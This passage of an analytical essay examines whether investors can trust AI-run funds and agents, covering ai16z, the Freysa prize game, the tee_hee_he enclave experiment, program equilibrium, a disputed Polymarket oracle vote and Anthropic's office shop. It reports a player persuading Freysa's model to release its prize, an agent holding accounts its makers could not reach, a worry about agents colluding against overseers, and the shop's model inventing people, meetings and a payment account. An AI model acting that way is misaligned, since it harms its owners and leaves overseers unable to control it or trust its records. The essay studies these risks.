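Shaw Walters, a software developer, launched the fund ai16z on October 24, 2024. Its name plays on a16z, the usual abbreviation for Andreessen Horowitz, and its persona, "Marc AIndreessen", imitated that firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen. In a launch statement under the persona's name, ai16z (2024) announced that it would operate "with a high degree of autonomy" in its early stages. It said the AI would eventually run inside a secure enclave, an area of a processor designed to stop the machine's owner from reading or changing what happens there.

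Notes from an online discussion the following day, ai16z's *X Space 10-25-24* (2024), give a more modest account. The software could search Twitter, reply to people and write new posts every few hours without human input, apart from occasional fixes. It could not yet trade, though the developers were working on that and wrote some of the code live during the session. The notes list autonomous trading as a goal, to replace humans acting on the AI's behalf.

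In the planned trading system, token holders would recommend investments to the AI, and the software would calculate how much money it would have made by following each person's advice. A person's influence would rise or fall with the quality of their tips, and would also increase with the number of tokens they owned. According to the project's documentation, *Marc AIndreeson*, the software would at first score people on simulated trades and hold no tokens. The developers also hoped to add "futarchy", in which betting markets on the likely results guide decisions, so that people could influence the AI without fully controlling it.

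In a recap of the first week, ai16z (2024) reports that human partners also managed the project's Twitter account. An investor who held 16% of the tokens had given up about 11 percentage points to pay for development, and that money sat in a wallet that needed several people's signatures. The crypto news site Protos reported in *Marc Andreessen’s crypto-trading AI breakthrough is human-operated* that no AI operated any fund on daos.fun, the platform that hosted ai16z.

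The project's own notes support Protos's account of the first weeks, when the software chose what the persona posted and people executed the transactions. It's less clear how much trading the software did by itself later. An investor who bought in October 2024 because they trusted the AI's judgement was in practice relying on Walters and his partners.

### What the platform's code guaranteed

The code did give holders a way to redeem their tokens. *Analyzing daos.fun* (Azuma, 2024) explains that a creator vetted by the platform set a target and had one week to raise the money in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. Contributors received tokens in return. The creator could then invest the money freely in other tokens on Solana until the fund's end date, when the platform would freeze the wallet. Holders could then burn (destroy) their tokens to receive a share of what the wallet held.

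The end date for ai16z was October 24, 2025, according to The Block's *Marc Andreessen shoutouts help AI-powered VC fund ai16z* (2024). Solana Compass' *DAOs.fun* notes that creators could close a fund early and received a payment when it closed. Until the end date, holders could sell only while the market value of the fund's tokens exceeded the amount it had originally raised.

The value of the redemption promise depended on what a holder had paid for the tokens. The fund raised about $75,000. A few days after the launch, its wallet held about $800,000 of assets, while the market valued its tokens at $47 million. If the original contributors received all the tokens, someone who put in $750 got 1% of them and a claim on about $8,000 of assets. Someone who bought the same 1% at the market price paid $470,000, and redemption would return about $1.70 for every $100 they spent, before the creator's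 cut.

Even the $800,000 value was uncertain, because most of it was in DegenAI, another of Walters's tokens. According to notes from the day after the launch, a large amount of DegenAI had moved into the fund, and according to the first-week recap, an 8% share for the creator would go towards buying more. The redemption code would have divided these tokens correctly, but their price depended heavily on demand for Walters's other project. If thousands of holders had redeemed at once and tried to sell, the price would probably have collapsed.

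### From redemption to settlement

Andreessen Horowitz asked the project to change its name because people were confusing it with the firm. In January 2025 the project became ElizaOS, after the software framework for AI agents that Walters's company, Eliza Labs, was building. The token kept its old name until the autumn. The Block's *Eliza Labs migrating from 'experimental' ai16z token to elizaOS* (2025) reports that holders could exchange each old token for six new ones. By then the old token had fallen about 96% from its peak.

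Holders received six new tokens for each old one, but the total supply grew tenfold, from 1.1 billion tokens to 11 billion. A holder with 1% of the old supply, or 11 million tokens, received 66 million, which was 0.6% of the new supply. The other 40% of the new supply went to other people. A newsletter by ElizaOS (2025) describes this share as four tokens to developers for every six that went to holders. The ratio was public in September, but a holder couldn't work out her new share without also knowing the new total.

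The conversion also depended on staff decisions. Only tokens held in non-exchange wallets before a set minute on November 11 converted automatically. People whose tokens were on an exchange or in a trading pool had to send a support request and wait for someone to review it.

The date for redeeming the original tokens fell during these events. It is unclear whether the wallet froze on schedule or whether anyone redeemed. The Block's report on the exchange, published a month before that date, does not mention redemption. It describes the new token as a "utility token" with a treasury behind it, which suggests that holders who converted were trading a claim on a fund for something much vaguer.

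In April 2026 an investor, Gorka Pikabea, sued Walters, Eliza Labs and others in a federal court in New York. According to Claim Depot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm*, he alleged that the defendants had exaggerated the AI's role, diluted the holders by 40% without telling them beforehand, and given the extra tokens to insiders. He also said that blockchain data showed sales from a wallet linked to one of the fund's partners just before an announcement that lowered the price.

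The project's developers called the suit meritless. One of them said they had code to prove they had built everything they had committed to, according to a community update from ElizaOS (2026). That would answer a claim that the software did not exist, but it would not show who made the fund's investment decisions, because people could have operated the wallet themselves even if the program worked.

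No court ruled on the allegations. In August 2026 Walters announced that the project had settled by giving a group of holders its remaining treasury and available funds, according to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026). He called the claim "ridiculous" but said the project could not afford to fight it. He also declared the token dead and ruled out further support or buybacks. The Defiant's *Eliza Labs' Shaw Walters Says ai16z Token Is 'Dead'* put the tokens' total value at about $305,000, down from $2.5 billion at one time.

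The size of the settlement is unclear, but the project could not pay for its defence, so it probably had little money left. Walters is keeping the intellectual property and starting again. The holders' money and enthusiasm helped build the Eliza framework, which may be the most valuable thing the project produced, but their original redemption right covered only the contents of the fund's wallet.

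### Custody without judgement

In both funds, the code governed who could move the assets and how to divide them. Code could do both jobs, although The DAO's did them badly because of a programming error. It could not ensure that a contractor would deliver what The DAO's voters had paid for, or that ai16z's managers would invest honestly.

Better programming would not have changed that. Suppose two managers each hold 100 under the same redemption code. One researches an investment carefully and loses 60 on it. The other spends 60 on a worthless token his brother issued. Both wallets now contain 40, and the code pays each investor the correct share of 40 in either case, because it has no information that would distinguish bad luck from theft.

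A public blockchain can still help the investors in the dishonest fund. It records the purchase permanently, and if they can link the token to the manager's brother, they have evidence they might never have got from a private ledger. That evidence raises p, the chance of proving a breach, in the condition G ≤ p(S + V). Pikabea tried to use the record in this way, but he needed a court to hear the evidence and defendants he could name, and most of the money had gone by the time he sued.

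Part of ai16z's appeal was the idea that an AI would be harder to corrupt than a human manager. The launch statement promised "incorruptibility" once the AI was inside its enclave. An enclave could have stopped Walters from overriding the software's trades, but the software could still have filled the wallet with DegenAI if its instructions favoured that token. Investors would have needed to know what those instructions were and whether anyone could change them.

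## Freysa and tee_hee_he: agents that alone control an account

ai16z's investors had faced the risks of both human interference and bad decisions by the AI. Two experiments from the autumn of 2024 separated these risks. The tee_hee_he experiment locked the agent's builders out of its Twitter account and digital wallet. The Freysa experiment let a language model pay out a prize that grew to about $47,000, and invited the public to talk it into doing so.

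### An instruction to keep the money

Freysa's developers instructed the model never to release the prize. The instruction ended with "this rule and system cannot change under any circumstances", according to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024). Players paid in ether for every message. The first cost $10, and the price rose by 0.78% with each message, up to $4,500. The prize pool received 70% of the fees.

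The pool started at $3,000, according to SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa*, a summary of the game's published code. After 1,500 failed attempts, a timer would start, and the game would end if players stopped trying. Anyone could read the model's instruction and the game's rules. The model itself decided whether to transfer the money, and could do so by calling a function.

195 players made 482 attempts before one of them got the model to approve releasing the $47,316.05. The code worked as designed, paying when the model approved a transfer, so nobody had to break into the wallet or alter the program. The supposedly unchangeable rule was only text in the model's input, alongside the players' messages, and nothing in the code enforced it.

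The model had refused 481 of 482 messages, or 99.8%. If each message independently has a 0.2% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 482 succeeds is 1 − 0.998^482, or about 62%. Players also learn from their failures, so a message's chance of succeeding probably rises as a game goes on.

The fees did little to protect the prize. The last message cost $449.22, according to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*, and anyone who thought they had a 1% chance of winning would have found that worth paying. The vending company's operator would have even less protection, since customers and suppliers can write to it for free.

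A spending cap of the kind Gong recommends would have reduced the loss. If the code had released no more than $1,000 a day, the winner would have received $1,000 and the developers would have had a day to respond. With the same cap, a vending operator would need four days to pay a $4,000 invoice, but an investor would still want one. If the prize had been her money, she would have had no grounds to complain about the code and would have had to recover the $47,316 from a stranger.

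Freysa's players also had to trust the developers about who was answering them. Players could read the instruction, but they had no obvious way to confirm that the refusals came from a language model and not from one of the developers. According to SourcePulse, the published material does not specify the exact model or its configuration.

### Locking the makers out

People from Nous Research, an AI developer, and Flashbots, a research organisation that works on Ethereum, built tee_hee_he and set out to prove that nobody was secretly operating it. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* uses Truth Terminal, an AI persona on Twitter, as an example of the problem. Its operators copied its posts to Twitter by hand, and followers could not tell whether the operators had changed anything. The operators could promise to stop interfering, but someone who has seen a password cannot prove that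 they have forgotten it.

The solution was to let a program choose the password in a place where no person could see it. The agent's software ran in a secure enclave on an Intel processor. The enclave contained a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and gave administrators no way to log in. The handover went like this:

1. The program generated the private key for an Ethereum wallet inside the enclave and never sent it out.
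2. The makers gave the program the login for an email account. The program checked that the account had no recovery options, then replaced the password with one it had generated itself.
3. The program logged in to Twitter, set a new password there, and linked the account to the same email address. It removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions, since the makers could have used these to get back in.
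4. Immediately after the password change, the enclave produced a remote attestation, a signed statement from the hardware identifying the program that was running. It included the name of the Twitter account.
5. Seven days after launch, the program was to print the account's credentials in a log that the makers could read, so that they could recover the account or hand it to another agent.

Between the attestation and the release, the agent posted every 30 minutes through an access token it had obtained from Twitter.

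Many email providers help registered users who have lost a password, and that help would have let the makers take the Twitter account back. The makers therefore used a service called Cock.li, which allowed accounts with no means of recovery.

Nous Research describes the timed release only for the account's credentials and does not mention the wallet key. If the key existed only inside the enclave, a crash could have made any ether in the wallet permanently unreachable. A key that nobody can recover would protect an investor's money from the founder, but nobody could rescue the money if the machine failed. A release date would reduce that risk, but the investor's would have to be at least 25 months away. Until then, nobody could correct a mistake in the program unless the program allowed updates.

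People wanted to invest in tee_hee_he anyway. According to a timeline in Phala's *truth of AI Agent*, someone created a token named for the agent 34 minutes after its makers announced it on October 29. Neither the agent nor its makers had issued the token, so nothing in the enclave gave the token's buyers a claim on the agent's wallet.

### What an attestation can show

tee_hee_he's attestation had four main parts. One was a hash of the entire virtual machine and its settings. The others were the account name, the state of the hardware's firmware, and a chain of signatures leading back to Intel. To check it, an outsider reads the published source code, builds the program from it, computes the hash and compares the result with the signed one. If they match, the program she has read is the one that took over the account.

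| What an investor might ask | What the attestation shows |
|---|---|
| Which program is running? | The one whose hash matches the published code |
| Can the makers take the password or the wallet key? | No, if the hardware is secure and the code does not release them |
| Is the model that writes the posts the one they named? | Nothing, because the model ran elsewhere |
| Can the makers switch the agent off? | Nothing, and they could |
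| What will the agent decide to do? | Nothing |

The third row is a serious gap because the language model ran outside the enclave, which held the accounts, the agent's memory and the loop that kept it running. The program sent its prompts to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models, and the makers acknowledged relying on it to do so faithfully. Anyone who could alter the replies could have steered the agent without access to its password.

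The makers also admitted that they could shut down the one machine that ran the agent. Agents with wallets generally have this limit. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that a wallet lets an agent pay without human approval but does not make it independent, because its operators can still shut down the servers it needs.

An agent that paid for its own servers would depend less on its makers. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes how an agent could do this from its own wallet if it earned more than it spent. In one version, the agent keeps a private wallet for running costs and pays part of its revenue into a second wallet that it shares with its developer. An investor could take the developer's place and receive her 30% through the shared wallet, but the agent would still decide what to sell and how much to spend.

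### Attacks on the enclaves

The first two rows of the table depend on the hardware. In 2025, researchers broke Intel's and AMD's enclaves and extracted keys used to sign attestations, using attacks that required physical access to the machine. With such a key, a dishonest operator could show investors an attestation for the agreed program while running a different one.

In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel responded that it had not undertaken to prevent physical attacks of this type. SecurityWeek reported that AMD took the same position on one of the attacks, and that the researchers confirmed software updates could not fix the weakness. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objected that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to guard against. This objection seems right for an AI-run company, because the server's owner may be the person the investor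 needs protection from.

Flashbots replied that the attacks did not affect its products, whose operators must use approved cloud data centres where an attacker could not easily reach the hardware. It was also working on a way to prove that a machine is in such a data centre, and on hardware that can withstand physical attack. An investor could likewise insist that an independent cloud company host the enclave. She would then have to trust that company, but it would risk losing other customers if it tampered with the enclave.

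In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed a flaw in AMD's enclaves that let a malicious cloud host use software alone to read and change protected memory and forge attestations, as Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports. tee_hee_he used Intel's technology, so this flaw would not have affected it. Still, an investor should treat an attestation as strong evidence rather than proof, and limit how much money depends on it.

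### Programs that read each other

Even a perfect attestation only identifies a program, so the investor still needs to work out from the program's text what it will do. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) showed how much two parties can achieve when they can do this. Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge's *Program equilibrium* (2013) traces the idea to a 1988 paper by Howard.

In Tennenholtz's example, two programmers face a prisoner's dilemma over whether to share their disk space. Both do better if both share than if neither does, but each does best by refusing while the other shares. The payoffs below follow *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), with the first programmer's payoff first in each pair.

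| | Second shares | Second refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First shares | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First refuses | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second programmer shares, the first gets 3 by refusing and 2 by sharing. If the second refuses, the first gets 1 by refusing and 0 by sharing. Refusing is better either way, and the same goes for the second programmer, so both refuse and get 1 each. A promise to share would change nothing, because each would still gain by breaking it.

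Now suppose that each programmer hands in a program instead of choosing directly. A computer runs both programs, and each can read the other's text before acting. Both programmers hand in this one:

*If the other program is identical to this one, share. Otherwise, refuse.*

The texts match, so both programs share and each programmer gets 2. If the first programmer switches to a program that always refuses, the texts no longer match, so the second program also refuses and the first programmer gets 1. Switching to a program that always shares would yield 0. Neither programmer can gain by handing in a different program, so Tennenholtz calls the pair a program equilibrium.

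Tennenholtz extends this to games with more players and more choices. Programs of this kind can support any outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the others could hold that player to if they all tried to keep it low. Each program contains a punishment for any player who submits a program with different text.

Cooperation is still not guaranteed, because two programs that always refuse are also in equilibrium, as Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. They also worry that AI agents that can inspect one another will collude against the people overseeing them. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* raises the more practical problem that adding a single comment to one program makes the other refuse, even though the comment doesn't change how the first program behaves.

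Later researchers designed programs that respond to what another program does rather than how its code is written. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes one that shares without checking a small fraction of the time, say 5%. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and copies what that program does. When two such programs run against each other, each simulation may start another. Because the chain has a 5% chance of stopping at every step, it ends after 20 programs on average. The last program shares, and each program before it copies the next one and shares too.

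Another design shares only if it can find a proof, below a certain length, that the other program will share with it. Duclaux and colleagues explain that two such programs both share if the length limit is high enough. This is surprising because each needs a proof about the other, so they might seem stuck.

### Using readable code in a funding deal

Tennenholtz assumes that the computer runs exactly the programs the players handed in. In a business deal, an attestation can show that the agreed program is the one running. Suppose the vending investor is considering a second payment of 100. She and the company agree on a short program that receives the revenue from sales paid in digital currency and sends her 30% before the operator can spend anything. Her own smart contract holds the 100 until it receives an attestation with the agreed program's hash. If the company has changed the 30% to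 20%, the hash will differ and the contract will not release the 100.

This gives the investor reasons to believe the company's promise that depend little on its character. She can read the rule and see what it will do with each payment. The attestation shows that the running program matches the text she read, and the company cannot get the 100 with any other text. She also has to make sure the company cannot replace the program after the 100 arrives, for instance by having the agreed program keep sole control of the wallet.

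Companies already make conditional commitments without code. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* mentions legal contracts, in which each side commits on condition that the other does too, and shops' promises to match a competitor's price. A price-matching promise can keep prices high, because a rival that cuts its price knows the others will match the cut at once, leaving it few new customers. Like the copy-checking program, the promise works because competitors can read it and predict the response.

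### Why published weights are different

Duclaux and colleagues count a model's weights among the things that could serve as a program in this theory. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how a neural network turns an input into an output. This might suggest that an AI operator can make its promises credible by publishing its weights.

A hash of the weights would show that two companies run the same model, but not whether that model keeps promises. Anyone can read the line in the copy-checking program that determines what happens when the texts match, but a file of weights has no line about card sales or investors. All the weights together produce every response, and nobody can yet tell from them what the model will do in a new situation.

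The investor could run the published model herself. If she used the same settings and removed any randomness, her copy should usually give the same answer as the operator's. But to predict the operator's answer, she would have to know the input in advance. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10^94 possible messages only 20 fragments long, and a vending operator would also be reading emails, invoices and web pages. Freysa's model gave the right answer to 481 messages and the wrong one to the next.

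Proof would be better than testing because it could cover every input. Proof is feasible for a payment rule a few lines long. But nobody has a method of proving that a large language model will never hide card sales, and it isn't even clear how to define "hiding card sales" as a precise condition on the model's numerical inputs and outputs. Researchers can test for a model's goals, but the results are evidence about its behavior and do not bind it.

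Publishing the weights might make the investor's position worse. A player with a copy of Freysa's model could have practised on it for free until a message worked, then paid for a single attempt. But publication would also let independent researchers look for problems, and an attestation that covered the weights would stop the company from quietly switching to another model. Both are worth having, but neither turns the model's statement that it will pay into a commitment.

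### Keeping the keys away from the model

A better arrangement is to let the model make proposals and have a short, readable program hold the keys. Flashbots tried something like this a few weeks before tee_hee_he, in a stunt with the digital-art project Azuki that let a well-known member of Azuki's community post from the Twitter account of a character named Bobu. Twitter's permission did not limit the number of posts, but the program in the enclave allowed only one (Flashbots 2024). Attested software could apply finer rules in the same way, for example by checking a proof before each payment.

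This might give the vending investor some control over the card account. A program in an enclave could keep the account's login and send her 30% of each day's card receipts before letting the model spend the rest.

Unlike Cock.li, a bank has to know who owns an account, and it will normally help that person replace a lost password. The company's founder could therefore phone the bank, prove who he is and take the account back from the program. Nous Research suggests that companies such as Stripe could run part of their login systems inside attested enclaves, which would make it easier for a program to hold an account there. For now, the investor would do better to have the payment company agree to send her the 30% directly and to accept no change without her signature. She would then hardly need the enclave for that account, though the operator could still open another account.

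## A disputed Polymarket bet: how a blockchain learns what happened outside it

A smart contract that holds a bond for the vending investor needs an oracle to report whether the company broke its promise. Polymarket, a betting site that runs on a blockchain, has used an outside oracle called UMA since 2022. In March 2025, UMA gave an answer that Polymarket considered premature, but the bets still paid out according to that answer.

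### The minerals market

Polymarket's users buy shares in an answer to a question. A "yes" share pays $1 if the answer is yes and nothing if it is no, so its price is a rough estimate of the probability of yes. In the disputed market, users bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with President Trump before April.

The rule was loose. According to its text on the data site Struct, any agreement involving Ukrainian rare earths counted if the two countries reached it by March 31. An announcement was enough, regardless of when the deal took effect. The evidence was to be official information from both governments.

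*Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* (Malwa, 2025) reports that the price of a "yes" share rose from 9 cents to $1 between March 24 and 25, although the governments had not announced a deal. "No" would also have been wrong, because a deal was still possible in the six days that remained. For such cases, UMA's system also allows the answer "too early", which pays nobody and keeps the question open.

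### How UMA reaches an answer

UMA is an "optimistic" oracle, meaning that it accepts an answer unless somebody objects. UMA's documentation describes the general process, and Polymarket adds a step of its own:

1. Polymarket posts the question with its rules, a reward, the size of the bond and the length of the challenge period.
2. Someone proposes an answer and puts up the bond. On Polymarket the bond is $750 and the reward is $2, according to Polymarket Guide's *UMA Oracle*.
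3. If nobody objects during the challenge period, the answer stands. The proposer gets the bond back and collects the reward.
4. Anyone who thinks the answer is wrong can dispute it by posting a bond too. On Polymarket the first dispute normally cancels the proposal and reopens the question. If someone disputes the next proposal as well, the question can go to a vote.
5. People who have staked (locked up) UMA's tokens vote in secret for 24 hours, then reveal their votes over the next 24. An answer needs at least 65% of the staked tokens to win.
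6. Stakers who voted for another answer, or didn't vote, lose some of their tokens to the majority. Whoever was wrong about the original proposal loses their bond, and part of it goes to the other side.

The vote rewards people for matching the majority, since no program can check whether the majority is right. Voters therefore earn the most by voting the way they expect others to vote, whether that answer is true or false. *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain prediction markets, warns that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth when large holders visibly support something else. Secret ballots reduce this risk, but UMA's voters also debate disputes openly on Discord.

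### Who voted for "yes"

CoinDesk's *A Contentious Ukraine Bet Leads to Clash Between Polymarket, UMA Communities* (2025) identified one of the "yes" voters as a wallet named BornTooLate.eth. The wallet held about 1.3 million tokens, which made its owner one of the five largest stakers. The Block's *Polymarket says governance attack by UMA whale to hijack a bet’s resolution* (2025) quotes a user who alleged that one person had cast 5 million tokens, a quarter of all the votes, from three accounts.

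If 5 million tokens were a quarter of the votes, the total was about 20 million, and "yes" needed at least 13 million to reach 65%, so holders of at least 8 million other tokens must also have voted "yes". Some may have feared the penalty for voting with the minority, and others may have thought the loose rule covered a deal that was not yet final.

Another user, whose post appears in *Governance Attack Strikes Polymarket*, blamed negligence. The user said Polymarket published its clarification only after voters had committed their secret votes and could no longer change them. The claim comes from one person, but it fits with the report in CoinGape's *Polymarket and UMA to Strengthen Monitoring Systems After ‘Ukraine Rare Earth’ Incident* that Polymarket soon afterwards promised more timely clarifications.

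A few large holders could control other votes, whatever happened in this one. Later in 2025, *SoK* found that the top five wallets held 45.6% of the votes and the top 13 held more than 65%, enough to decide any question by themselves. Many voters also have money on the bets they judge, which UMA does nothing to prevent. A Wall Street Journal analysis, carried in Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes over a year, nearly one in five of the total, at least one voter had a financial stake in the result.

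Polymarket refused to give refunds because, in its words, this "wasn't a market failure". It had overturned a UMA vote the year before, in a market about whether Trump's son Barron was involved in a cryptocurrency. It could therefore have helped the losing bettors, but they had no right to that help, just as The DAO's investors had no right to be rescued.

### What it costs to control a vote

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) explains that UMA's designers intended that buying enough tokens to corrupt a vote would cost more than the corruption could earn. CoinDesk estimated at the time that buying 1.3 million tokens would have cost over $2 million, or about $1.54 each. BornTooLate.eth had been buying for more than a year, so the price may have been different on the day of the vote. At $1.54, the 13 million tokens needed to win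 alone would cost about $20 million, nearly three times the market's trading volume.

The prize was much smaller than $7 million because a share adds to trading volume each time someone trades it. CoinDesk reports that the biggest winner made about $55,000 and the biggest loser lost about $73,000.

But an attacker can sell the tokens afterwards, so the cost of an attack is mainly the fall in their price. UMA makes stakers wait a week to withdraw, and expects the price to drop sharply in that week if they have corrupted a vote. Five million tokens at $1.54 are worth $7.7 million, so a 1% fall would cost their owner $77,000, more than the biggest winner made.

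The minerals vote therefore looks like a poor way to make money, which supports UMA's argument about incentives. But UMA's voters gave a wrong answer even though nobody had much to gain from one. Making corruption expensive does not protect the oracle's accuracy against voters who misread a rule, follow the crowd or have motives other than profit.

The protection also weakens as the bets grow. In June 2026 a $345 million market on a peace deal with Iran was stuck in a dispute over whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent" (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). By comparison, $20 million is small. The same tokens decide every dispute, so an attacker could also collect on several bets at once.

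### The case for UMA

UMA's defenders point out that voters rarely have to decide anything. In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) counted 159,447 proposed answers on Polymarket up to November 30, 2025, and only 1,604 disputes, about 1%. Of these, 1,403 led to a reset of the question. A Polymarket spokeswoman told the Journal that 0.2% of the site's contracts reach a vote.

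By the time of the Journal's article, Polymarket's users had disputed more than 1,150 bets in 2026, more than in all of 2025. Still, a low dispute rate is good evidence of accuracy when the facts are public. For example, thousands of people know the score of a football match, and any of them can earn part of a $750 bond by challenging a false report of it.

The bond works well against careless proposers. Someone who risks $750 to earn $2 will lose money on average unless they are at least 99.7% sure of the answer. It does much less to deter a proposer who has also bet on the result. With $55,000 to win, proposing a false answer pays on average if it has more than about a 1.3% chance of being accepted.

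Hart Lambur, UMA's chief executive, told DL News that voters want their tokens to gain value and that the tokens would be worthless if the system were "broken or manipulated". This gives voters whose wealth is mostly in UMA tokens a strong incentive to vote honestly. The incentive is weaker for a voter with $10,000 in tokens and $50,000 at stake in a bet, who would lose only $1,000 on the tokens if a bad decision cut their price by 10%.

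A UMA voter known as Scout, who admitted to the Journal that he bet on disputes while voting on them, argued that voters without a stake spend "five minutes max" on research. He may well be right, but people with money at stake could do the research and present their evidence without also voting, as the parties to a lawsuit do.

### What changed after March 2025

Polymarket first tightened the wording. A follow-up market on a minerals deal, which Struct also records, required both countries to have signed or formally adopted the agreement. A signature is much easier to establish than an agreement in principle.

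Polymarket's newer contracts also use a version of UMA that can restrict who proposes answers. Nechepurenko counted disputes over about 0.3% of first proposals under this version and about 1.4% under the previous one. The restriction may have lowered the rate, but the questions may also have been easier, and Polymarket's help page still described proposing as open to anyone. In a more recent UMA contract audited by the security firm OpenZeppelin, an approved party settles undisputed answers, while disputes still go to the token holders.

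The main changes affect who can propose an answer and how clear the question is. The vote remains, and voters can still bet on the outcome. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, called the dispute process "messy" in March 2026 and promised improvements without giving details.

### An oracle for the vending company

Suppose the vending company has to report its card sales to an oracle every month. If the oracle reports card sales of 10, the code can take the investor's full 6 from the 10 it receives on-chain, and the operator can cover its other costs from the bank. If the operator reports only 4 to the oracle, the code takes 4.2 and the investor loses 1.8.

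An oracle with a challenge period has one advantage over a lawsuit, which is that the dispute comes before the payment. The operator gains G only if its false report survives. If p is the chance that someone disputes the report and wins, and S is the bond, lying does not pay on average when

(1 − p)G ≤ pS

With G = 1.8 and p = 0.5, a bond of 1.8 is enough. If p is only 0.1, the bond has to be 16.2, although the company can use the same bond again each month.

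For the vending company, p could easily be that low, because no crowd is watching its sales and the investor cannot see the card account. A year without disputes might mean only that nobody could prove a report false. UMA acknowledges that it can verify real-world events only where voters can find public, credible evidence, so an investor whose only evidence is her own count of customers could dispute a false report and still lose her bond.

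An oracle is therefore much more useful for some facts than for others.

| Fact | Evidence | What an oracle could report |
|---|---|---|
| Card sales | Independent record, kept by the payment company | The total for a named account |
| Delivery of stock | Independent record, kept by the carrier | That a parcel arrived, though not what was in it |
| A safety inspection | Independent record, kept by the inspector | The date and the result |
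| Stock thrown away | The operator's record only | The operator's own figure |
| The reason for a discount | The operator's record only | The operator's own explanation |
| Whether the machines are "well stocked" | Needs judgement | The decision of someone both sides have named |

The investor hardly needs a vote to settle the facts that have an independent record. The payment company, carrier or inspector could sign its report digitally, and the smart contract could check the signature. The investor would still have to trust whoever signed, but a payment company with thousands of customers has little reason to lie for one of them.

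If only the operator keeps a record, an oracle adds almost nothing, because it would be repeating the operator's claim. AI agents that run shops have already given false reports. Activity logs like those Delaware's bill would require have the same weakness if the operator writes them and nobody else can check them. The investor can pay for an independent record, for example by sending someone to count the inventory, or she can avoid terms that depend on facts that only the operator records.

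Token voting is weakest on terms that need judgement, as the arguments over "agree" and "permanent" suggest. The company could replace "well stocked" with "at least 80% of the slots are full when an inspector visits", much as Polymarket replaced an agreement with a signature. But an operator could meet that test by filling the machines with crisps nobody buys. A named arbitrator who understands the trade could catch this, and would probably judge it better than anonymous token holders.

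### Proving what a bank's website displayed

A bank may be unwilling to sign reports for a smart contract, but the account holder can prove, without the bank's help, what its website displayed. A screenshot isn't enough, because anyone can edit one. A recording of the encrypted connection isn't enough either, because the account holder could forge it. His browser shares secret keys with the bank's server and uses them to check that each message came from the bank and wasn't altered on the way. He could use the same keys to write a false message that passes the check.

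The open-source project TLSNotary solves this by adding another party, the notary. The operator's software and the notary each hold only part of the browser's keys, and they run the connection together without showing each other their parts, so the operator cannot forge a message from the bank. Once the page arrives, the operator's software commits cryptographically to its exact contents and cannot change them later. The software can then reveal the balance and hide everything else, and the notary signs a statement that the smart contract can check.

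The notary has to be independent, because a dishonest notary and the operator could together forge a proof of anything. If the contract pays out on the notary's signature, the investor shouldn't be the notary, since she could sign a false statement in her own favour.

Even a perfect proof shows only what the site displayed at one moment. The operator could borrow money for an hour to inflate a balance. Because a proof about one account can't rule out others, the operator could also open a second account and send 6 of its 10 in card sales there. A proof from the first account would correctly show sales of 4, and the investor would again lose 1.8.

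She can look for a second account by buying from the machines herself. If she pays by card and asks for a proof that lists every transaction in the disclosed account, her purchases should be there, and her card statement would be independent evidence of any that are missing. If the operator sends each sale to the hidden account with a 60% chance, the chance that five test purchases all land in the disclosed account is 0.4^5, or about 1%. If the operator instead connects only some machines to the hidden account, she has to buy something from every machine.

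## Shops run by Claude: does an AI operator keep its word?

The vending investor's choice of how large a bond to require and how closely to watch the operator should depend on whether it keeps promises it could break. Some evidence comes from shops that AI models have run. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Andon Labs has since tested newer models in a simulated vending business and opened a real store. None of these businesses owed an investor a share of its sales, but they all made promises to somebody.

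### The shop in Anthropic's office

The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which the staff called Claudius, ran it. Claudius was instructed to make a profit by stocking popular products, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, it could search the web, keep notes, set the checkout prices and talk to customers on Slack. It could also email wholesalers and hire human help. Andon Labs' staff answered those emails, restocked the shelves for an hourly fee, and played the wholesaler without telling the model.

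Claudius ran the shop for about a month and lost money. When an employee offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind, though six cans sell online for $15. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without checking what they cost, and it lost the most on a large order of metal cubes that it sold for less than it had paid.

Other mistakes bear more directly on whether an investor could believe what Claudius said. For a time, it told customers to send Venmo payments to an account it had made up. It described a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, but she did not exist. When a real employee there pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at the Simpsons' address. The next morning it told customers it would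 deliver their orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Its notes later recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place.

Claudius had nothing obvious to gain from most of these inventions, so an investor can't assume that an AI operator's records are accurate just because the operator has no reason to falsify them. An auditor who found an invented meeting in a human manager's records, by contrast, would suspect a cover-up.

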